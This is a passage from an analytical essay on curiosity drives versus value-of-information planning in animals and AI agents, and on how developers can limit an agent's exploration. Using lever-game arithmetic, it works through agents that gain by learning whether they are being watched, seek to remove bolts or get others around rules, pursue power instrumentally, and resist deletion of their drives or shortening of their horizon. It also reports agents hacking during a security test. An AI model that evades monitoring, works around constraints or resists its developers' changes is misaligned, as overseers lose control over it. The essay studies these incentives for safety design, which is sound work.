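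A planner that overestimated how useful information would be could also give up reward for it. This might explain a person's first few choices, especially if the person misunderstood the instructions, and the 2024 study included a questionnaire to check for this. The effect of uncertainty came from participants who knew that the colours indicated information, not extra coins. Mistakes are a poor explanation of the monkeys' choices. In the version that varied the timing, one monkey made more than 40,000 choices and another more than 87,000, and they still valued information that had never got them any extra juice, though a planner that learned from its results should have stopped valuing it.

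Carruthers, a philosopher whom Nagel discusses, thinks curiosity is much like ordinary inquiry, except that people judge it by their long-standing interests instead of their current goals. On this view, some apparent curiosity is planning over a very long horizon. This could explain why someone wants to understand a magic trick, but it is harder to see what lasting interest a monkey serves by learning the size of its next drink four seconds early.

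Macaques and people very probably have some built-in preference that makes them seek information they can't use. The evidence that they find knowledge itself rewarding, rather than good news, is weaker. An agent that preferred good news would avoid a medical test it expected to go badly, whereas an agent that found knowledge rewarding would take the test.

### What evolution's solution implies for a machine

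If evolution gave capable animals a curiosity drive, perhaps a capable machine needs one too. In support, Nagel argues that AlphaZero managed without curiosity because it could see the whole board and its games were short, whereas an animal sees only part of its surroundings and seldom gets food or water as a direct result of what it notices. Nagel cites Baldassarre, who argues that animals learn badly when a reward comes long after the behaviour that earned it, so they would never learn long chains of actions from food and water alone.

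This explains why a drive is useful to an animal, but the explanation depends on the animal's limits. An animal may do better with a reward that makes up for its poor planning, like the limited agents that Singh and his colleagues described. The argument therefore applies only to machines with similar limits.

The best drive also depends on the agent's environment. In *Merits of Curiosity* (Open Mind, 2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents that began with no knowledge of a maze, built a model of it as they moved, and planned to collect one of six curiosity rewards. The researchers measured how quickly each agent found every place, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

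Information gain usually worked best for finding places and building an accurate model, and novelty for spreading visits evenly, but the ranking changed with the shape of the maze. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding all the places when most of them formed a single line, but among the worst when the same places formed a branching tree, because the agent went to unvisited places without trying every turning on the way. Agents rewarded for surprise lingered in rooms where their moves had partly random results. Agents rewarded for empowerment explored poorly everywhere, because they avoided places where they didn't yet know what their actions would do.

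An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score across 135 kinds of maze, and agents with this mixture also did very well at collecting ordinary rewards. The exploration comparisons included only other curiosity rewards and an agent that moved at random, not a Bayes-adaptive planner that explored for the sake of a task. The study therefore helps designers choose between drives for a curious agent that starts from nothing, but it gives little evidence that a planner needs a curiosity drive.

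The argument from evolution is also weaker because a drive's usefulness depends on its surroundings. A drive that suited ancestral monkeys could work poorly in a hospital robot, just as the starling's rule works poorly in a laboratory. Not every animal prefers the informative option, either. Goldfish learned how a similar task worked but did not show this preference, though they may still have a drive to explore new places or objects.

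People are the best evidence for the other side, because they plan better than any other animal and still pay for news they can't use. The ability to plan has not replaced their drive. But evolution modifies what is already there. People descend from animals that planned much less well, and each person begins as an infant who can hardly plan at all. A drive that is essential for an infant could remain in an adult because it does little harm, or because removing it would take a mutation that never occurred. *A neural network for information seeking* (2019) suggests that the drive could also help a learner, because an animal that likes resolving uncertainty will probably get better at learning in which cases resolving it is useful. The animal would then learn the calculation through the drive, much as in Byrnes's proposal for a temporary curiosity reward.

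If the drive mainly helps the young to learn, young animals should give up more than old ones to get the same useless information. Ajuwon and colleagues write that almost nothing is known about how this preference develops with age. They suggest testing cuttlefish, which live only about two years, so that researchers could follow the preference through an entire life.

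## What each design implies for limiting exploration later

Suppose the hospital robot keeps opening doors and looking into rooms, and the hospital wants it to stop. If the robot opens doors because of a curiosity reward, the programmer can delete the reward. If it opens them because it has worked out that one might lead to a quicker route, there is no separate reward to delete, so the programmer has to change what the robot stands to gain by opening them or lock the doors.

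### Deleting a curiosity reward

Suppose an agent at the two levers gets the usual payments plus a bonus of 0.25 for its first pull of an untried lever. On its last pull it values B at 0.41 + 0.25 = 0.66 and A at 0.6, so it pulls B. If the developer sets the bonus to zero, the agent values B at 0.41 and pulls A. The developer can make this change without knowing anything about the levers or whatever else the agent was curious about.

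While the bonus is active, it competes with everything else in the reward function. Byrnes worried that the curious AI outside the burning house might stop to watch instead of saving him. When someone suggested that curiosity would help with the rescue because a curious AI would consider more options, Byrnes answered that this affects whether a rescue attempt would succeed, while he was asking whether the AI would try to rescue him at all.

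Even a small bonus can do serious harm. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 100 if the person survives, and each second of delay lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point, which lowers the expected reward by 1. If watching the flames earns a bonus of 2 per second, the AI watches, even though the person's survival is worth fifty times as much to it as a second of watching. An information-gain bonus would fade as the AI learned, so the AI would go in, but late. A prediction-error bonus might never fade, since flames flicker almost at random. The AI would then watch for the full hundred seconds, collecting 200 in bonuses and giving up the 100 for the person's survival.

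The developer could make a life count for 1,000, so that each second of delay lowered the score by 10. But they would also have to balance the bonus correctly against everything else people value, such as the privacy of the patients behind the doors. Deleting the bonus avoids this problem, and the robot would still look for the stairs.

How quickly the deletion works depends on how the agent uses its rewards. Byrnes describes a design that combines several drives into one total through adjustable weights, so a developer could change a weight and immediately change the agent's long-term plans. He compares this to nausea, which makes even planning to eat cake unpleasant. He also suggests keeping a separate prediction for each drive. On the last pull, these would divide B's appeal into 0.41 from payment and 0.25 from curiosity, so B would have lost without the curiosity. He considers this readout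 only a crude imitation of really understanding what the system is thinking.

An agent without a model changes much more slowly, because it acts on values stored from past experience. Suppose it plays one-pull games, each with a new lever B, and has stored a value of 0.66 for pulling an unfamiliar lever. After the developer deletes the bonus, each try moves the stored value 1% of the way towards the payment the agent just received. If every payment equals the average, the value takes 28 tries to fall below 0.6. So the agent unlearns the habit only by repeating the behaviour that the developer wanted to stop. If the developer freezes the agent after training, as is usual with language models, deleting the bonus has no effect, because the agent no longer learns from rewards.

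An agent given a temporary curiosity reward may keep useless habits along with useful ones. For example, a robot that opened doors for the bonus could come to like opening doors. People form habits in a similar way. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and after a while he was taking it out without knowing why. A developer can check for such habits by offering the agent an unfamiliar lever on its last pull.

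Deleting a curiosity reward may also sacrifice less useful learning than the name suggests, since Viteri and colleagues found several such rewards whose perfect maximisers prefer an uninformative activity to an informative one. If the reward is of the kind that cancels out over time, deleting it doesn't change what a perfect planner does.

### Limiting a planner that has no drive

The planner with only the task reward tries B because this raises its expected total reward by 0.09N − 0.28, where N is the number of pulls left. This behaviour follows from the agent's goal, horizon, prior and costs together, and no part of the reward function produces it alone. To stop it, the developer has to change at least one of those four enough to make the expected gain negative.

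If three or fewer pulls remain, the sum is already negative and the agent does not pull B. If more remain, the developer needs to make one of the following changes, whose size depends on the number of pulls left.

| Change that stops the agent trying B | 10 pulls left | 1,000 pulls left |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the chance that B is good to below | 0.12 | 0.0013 |
| Charge once for trying B, more than | 0.62 | 89.72 |
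| Charge for every pull of B, more than | 0.168 | 0.298 |
| Raise A's payment to above | 0.768 | 0.898 |

Shortening the horizon may be the simplest way to limit exploration, but it affects everything the agent does. A robot that cares only about its next three actions will not explore or charge its battery for tomorrow. The method also works only if the agent's horizon really is short. If the agent faces the same levers in twenty rounds of three pulls, remembers what happened and adds up its reward across rounds, its horizon is sixty pulls, and it will try lever B on the first pull.

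Changing the agent's beliefs is easy if B really is unlikely to be good, because the developer can show the agent the evidence. A false warning can work too, and may last a long time because, as with the dogmatic prior, the agent never tests it. But one piece of evidence from elsewhere can undo it. Suppose the developer has persuaded the agent that B has a 10% chance of being good, which is low enough that the agent won't try B with ten pulls left. If the agent then sees a green light on the meter that is right 80% of the time, its estimate rises to 31% and it tries B. It may also stop believing the developer's other warnings.

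Charging the agent for exploring is the most obvious deterrent, but the charge has to grow with the stakes. A single charge of 0.7 stops an agent with ten pulls left, but an agent with a thousand will pay it and expect to come out 89 ahead. If every payment is a hundred times larger, the agent with ten pulls will explore despite any charge below 62. A developer who tests a deterrent on short tasks with small rewards therefore learns little about whether it will work on long tasks with large ones.

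The deterrent also has to be larger if the agent might explore unnoticed. If the developer notices only one attempt in ten, the fine for an agent with a thousand pulls has to exceed 897. A fine of 1,000 makes the expected fine 100, which stops the agent. Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent whether anyone is watching. Nine times in ten the answer will be no, and the agent can then try B and expect to gain 89.72, so the offer is worth about 81 to it. The fine has stopped the agent from exploring the lever but given it a strong reason to investigate the developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a security test seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

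Two deterrents in the lever game work for any number of pulls. The first is a charge of 0.3 on every pull of B. With this charge, the good kind of B brings in 0.6, the same as A, so finding out which kind B is has no value. The second is a risk of losing all payments. With a thousand pulls, an agent expects 689.72 if it tries B and 600 if it doesn't, so it will accept a risk of up to 13% in order to try B. With ten pulls, it will accept up to about 9%. Because the possible loss grows with the total payments, a 14% risk deters the agent at any length of game. But such a threat also gives a capable agent an equally large reason to find out how to avoid the punishment.

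Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that eventually finds the best action in every computable world must try everything, so none of these limits is compatible with requiring that. Networks that learned to explore from task reward alone also have no bonus to delete, and they may respond to a change in penalties only if their training included such changes.

### An agent with both

A capable agent may both plan and have a curiosity reward. Suppose the planner at the levers gets a bonus of 0.25 for trying B. It then tries B whenever 0.09N − 0.28 + 0.25 is above zero, which is true even on the last pull.

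Deleting the bonus changes the agent's behaviour only when it has one, two or three pulls left. It then pulls A instead of B, and its average payment rises by 0.19, 0.10 or 0.01 respectively. With four or more pulls left, it still tries B. With a thousand left, a charge for trying B must exceed 89.72 to stop it, down from 89.97 with the bonus.

So deleting the curiosity drive removes exploration that served no goal and leaves the rest. If Byrnes is right that a sufficiently intelligent AI could lose its curiosity drive and keep its abilities, such an AI would also keep looking for information after the developer turned the drive off. If an agent works as well as ever without the drive, little of its useful exploration came from the drive, and the developer shouldn't expect it to explore much less on tasks that matter to the agent.

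By contrast, an agent that looks only one pull ahead stops exploring entirely when its curiosity bonus is removed, and it earns about 90 less reward over a thousand pulls. The bonus is an effective control for this agent because it has no other reason to explore. The control weakens as the agent's planning improves, even if the reward function stays the same.

Deleting the curiosity drive is still worth doing because it stops the agent from giving up what people want to learn something nobody needs, as in the burning house example. It does much less for a hospital that wants its robot to stay out of patients' files when those files would help the robot make deliveries.

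### Why a different goal may not help

The developer could also give the planner a different goal, but many goals give an agent a reason to seek information. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain aims are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. These aims usually include staying in existence, getting resources, keeping one's goals unchanged and getting information. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

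In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines an agent whose goal is chosen at random, under rules that favour no outcome over any other, and asks which of two situations it would probably choose. A situation gives the agent more power if it can bring about everything it could in the other situation and something else besides. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to choose the situation with more power.

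Free information increases power in this sense because, as in Good's theorem, it removes no options and lets the agent act differently depending on what it learns. Tarsney notes the connection and applies the same point to an agent that improves its own thinking to get more out of the evidence it already has.

The lever example shows how strong the effect is. Lever A pays 0.6, and lever B pays either 0.2 or 0.9. The agent gets one pull, and somebody offers to tell it beforehand which kind B is. Suppose the agent's goal is chosen at random, so it might prefer any of the three payments. If it likes 0.6 best, it pulls A whatever it hears, and if it likes 0.6 least, it pulls B. The answer is useful only if 0.6 is its second choice. That happens in two of the six possible orders of preference, one for an ordinary agent that wants high payments and one for an agent that wants low ones. So the answer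 helps a third of the possible goals and harms none. If the agent tosses a coin when it doesn't care, it accepts the offer two times in three.

This supports Omohundro and Bostrom, but less strongly than a list of universal aims might suggest. Even a tiny penalty for getting the answer would deter the two thirds of agents here that have no use for it, and Tarsney grants that information is almost never free. He also shows that a situation that gives an agent more power in one respect often gives it less in another, in which case his theorems may not predict what the agent will choose.

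*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that something being useful for many goals doesn't show how far agents will go to get it. The fear that AI will take permanent control from humanity depends on agents pursuing power to an extreme degree, and the paper finds the existing arguments that they will do so unsuccessful. The same distinction applies to information. Even a perfect answer about B is worth only 0.09 per pull to the ordinary agent, and a rational agent won't give up more than that to get it. But a goal with no natural end and a long horizon can make the total very large, as with the cheesecake-lover that spends a whole galaxy on trying out recipes.

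A developer who changes the goal should therefore expect the agent to look for different information. If the hospital rewards the robot for clean floors instead of deliveries, the robot will stop looking for shortcuts and start learning where people spill things.

### Designing away the reason to look

A developer can check whether a new goal will require a particular fact. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that uses a diagram of causes and effects. An earlier version, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used the term "observation incentives" for incentives to observe things that would help a system do well at its objective.

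To find out whether an agent has any reason to learn some fact X, the developer

1. draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, including the agent's decision, its reward, and an arrow into the decision from everything the agent can see,
2. adds an arrow from X to the decision, as though the agent could see X as well, and
3. checks whether X would still say anything about the reward once the decision and everything else the agent sees are fixed.

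In symbols, the agent has no reason to learn X if

X ⊥ U | D, other observations

where U is the part of the reward that the decision can affect, D is the decision, and ⊥ means that one thing carries no information about the other. The developer can read this off the diagram by following the paths between X and U. Something the agent already knows blocks a path that runs through it. A path is also blocked where two causes meet in a common effect, unless the agent knows that effect or one of its consequences.

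In the lever example, the agent's choice and the kind of lever B is both have arrows to the payment. If the choice is fixed at B, the path from B's kind to the payment is still open, so the agent may have a reason to learn what kind of lever B is. The colour of the lever owner's shirt has no path to the payment, so the agent has no reason to learn it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that this test finds every case that a diagram alone can rule out. An open path shows only that knowing the fact would be useful for some set of numbers. If the good kind of B yielded 0.55, the diagram would look the same, but knowing about B would have no value. So the test can rule out an unwanted incentive in a design, but a design that fails may still be harmless.

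The test suggests two ways to remove an incentive. One is to cut the link between the fact and the reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It has an incentive to manipulate the user's opinions, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. The program then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still tries to show posts the user would like.

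The same change works for exploration. If the developer pays the agent a fixed 0.41 for every pull of B, regardless of the outcome, what kind of lever B is no longer affects the agent's reward, and it will pull A every time. Over a thousand pulls, the developer gives up an expected 89.72 in real payments, which is what the agent's exploration was worth. The forecast must also stay fixed, because if the developer updates it whenever somebody tries B, trying B affects the agent's later pay and the agent again has a reason to explore.

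The other way is to give the agent something that makes the fact unnecessary. Suppose the robot has a reason to read patients' medical files because a diagnosis helps predict which ward a patient is in. If the hospital gives it an up-to-date list of each patient's ward, the files are no longer useful to it, as long as a diagnosis affects deliveries only through the patient's current ward. If the robot also plans tomorrow's round, a diagnosis may help it predict who is about to move, so the hospital would have to supply a list of planned transfers too.

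Taking information away can have the opposite effect. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and affects grades only through the school, so a model that sees the school gains nothing from also knowing the student's race. If the designers remove the school from the model's inputs to stop race from influencing predictions through it, the model could then improve its predictions by learning race from some other source. Likewise, at the levers, the 80% meter is worthless to an agent that already has the clairvoyant's answer, but worth 0.016 to an agent that has lost it. A developer who blocks one source of information should therefore check whether other sources have become more valuable to the agent.

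The test covers only a single decision, so to apply it to a planner, a developer has to treat a long plan as one decision or assume in advance how the agent will make its later choices. It shows whether an incentive may exist but not how strong it is, so it can't distinguish a charge of 0.62 from one of 89.72. The developer also has to know what causes what, which is hard in the kind of environment an agent would have reason to explore. For an agent with a curiosity reward, the diagram also needs an arrow from what the agent learns to its reward. Cutting the link between lever B and the payment would leave that arrow in place, so the agent would still have an incentive to learn.

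### Forbidding the action

A developer can also remove an action without changing the agent's reasons for taking it. If the developer bolts lever B in place, the agent can't pull it, regardless of how many pulls it has left or whether it has a curiosity reward. The main advantage of a hard constraint over a deterrent is that the developer doesn't have to estimate the agent's prior or horizon. A deterrent fails as soon as the stakes rise above what the developer expected.

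Restricting what the agent can do with an answer removes its reason to look for it. If the developer bolts the lever so that the agent can never pull B, the agent has no use for information about B. If the developer instead leaves the lever free but forbids reading the meter, the answer is as useful as before, so other ways of getting it become more valuable, such as asking another robot that has read the meter.

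But the agent now has a reason to get the bolt removed. With a thousand pulls left, removal is worth 89.72 to it, and a planner whose model includes bolts, screwdrivers and maintenance staff will take that into account. If the agent can't affect the bolt, the developer doesn't have to do anything more as the stakes rise. If the agent can remove the bolt or persuade somebody else to, the calculation is the same as for a deterrent, and the agent has to lose more by getting the bolt removed than B is worth to it.

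The agent's planner can instead have a fixed rule, such as "discard any plan that includes pulling B". The agent doesn't weigh the rule against anything, so higher stakes don't weaken it. It has a reason to change the rule only if a permitted plan that does so scores better than the alternatives. But as worded, the rule still allows a plan in which the robot asks a visitor to pull B, and listing every such workaround is as hard as foreseeing every use of a fact.

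Constraints and changed incentives fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to use them together. The hospital can lock the records room and also give the robot the ward list, so the robot has little reason to get past the lock.

### Would the agent drop the drive itself?

The agent, as well as the developer, may be able to change the reward function. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an agent might delete its own curiosity drive and rely on calculation instead. The drive would waste some of the agent's limited resources, for instance on useless puzzle games, and the agent could achieve more of its goals by using those resources elsewhere.

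They also argue that the change would not happen in the other direction, because an AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain nothing by adding a pleasant feeling to investigating. They compare this to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't make a person better at buying groceries, and might make them worse if they stood in the car park opening and closing the door.

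The argument against adding a drive is stronger than the argument for dropping one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to become an AI that wants happiness. Its future self would be content with the change, but its present self judges the change by the number of cubes, which would fall. The same reasoning can give an agent a reason to keep a curiosity drive. Consider again the agent that gets 0.25 for trying an unfamiliar lever, B, and has one pull left. Under its present reward function, which includes that bonus, pulling B is worth 0.66. If it first deletes its curiosity, it will pull A and get 0.6, so by its present standard it does better to stay curious.

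With a thousand pulls, the agent would try B with or without the drive, so it has no reason to object to deleting the drive or to delete it. The drive matters only when it leads the agent to do something the calculation would not, and in those cases the agent loses by giving it up.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to do things in an emotional way. Whether an agent would drop its curiosity drive then depends on whether it wants knowledge for its own sake or only feels pulled towards it. A student who wants a degree but keeps opening a puzzle game may be glad to delete the game, while somebody who loves puzzles will not. We expect an agent to drop a habit left over from a temporary bonus if it can recognise the habit and calculates well enough to do without it. A drive that is still part of what the agent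 wants is more likely to stay. An agent with little computing power may also keep a drive as a simple substitute for a calculation it can't carry out.

Either result makes it harder for the developer to limit exploration later. If the agent has replaced its drive, setting the bonus to zero no longer does anything, and the developer might not find out until they tried it. If the agent values its curiosity, it has a reason to stop the developer from deleting it, which is the convergent aim of keeping one's goals unchanged. This reason is stronger the more curiosity the agent expects to satisfy. On the last pull it would lose only 0.06, but a robot that gets 0.25 for each of a thousand unopened doors could lose up to 250. A planner without a drive also has a reason to resist changes, since it would lose 89.72 by its present standard if the developer cut its horizon from a thousand pulls to three.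 These figures apply to agents that maximise perfectly and understand their own design, and real agents may do neither.

| Design | Where its exploration comes from | How to limit it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity reward with little planning | The bonus | Set the bonus to zero | Habits, until new experience corrects them, or for good if the agent no longer learns |
| Planner with only the task reward | The value of information, given its goal, horizon, prior and costs | Shorten the horizon, raise costs with the stakes, supply the answer, make the answer useless, or block the action | A search for other useful facts, and for ways around the limit |
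| Planner with a curiosity reward | Both | Set the bonus to zero, then limit it as a planner | After the first step alone, all exploration that serves its goal |
| Curiosity reward during training only | Knowledge and habits from training, and any planning it has learned | Test for useless habits and retrain, then limit it as a planner | Exploration that serves its goal, and any habits the tests missed |
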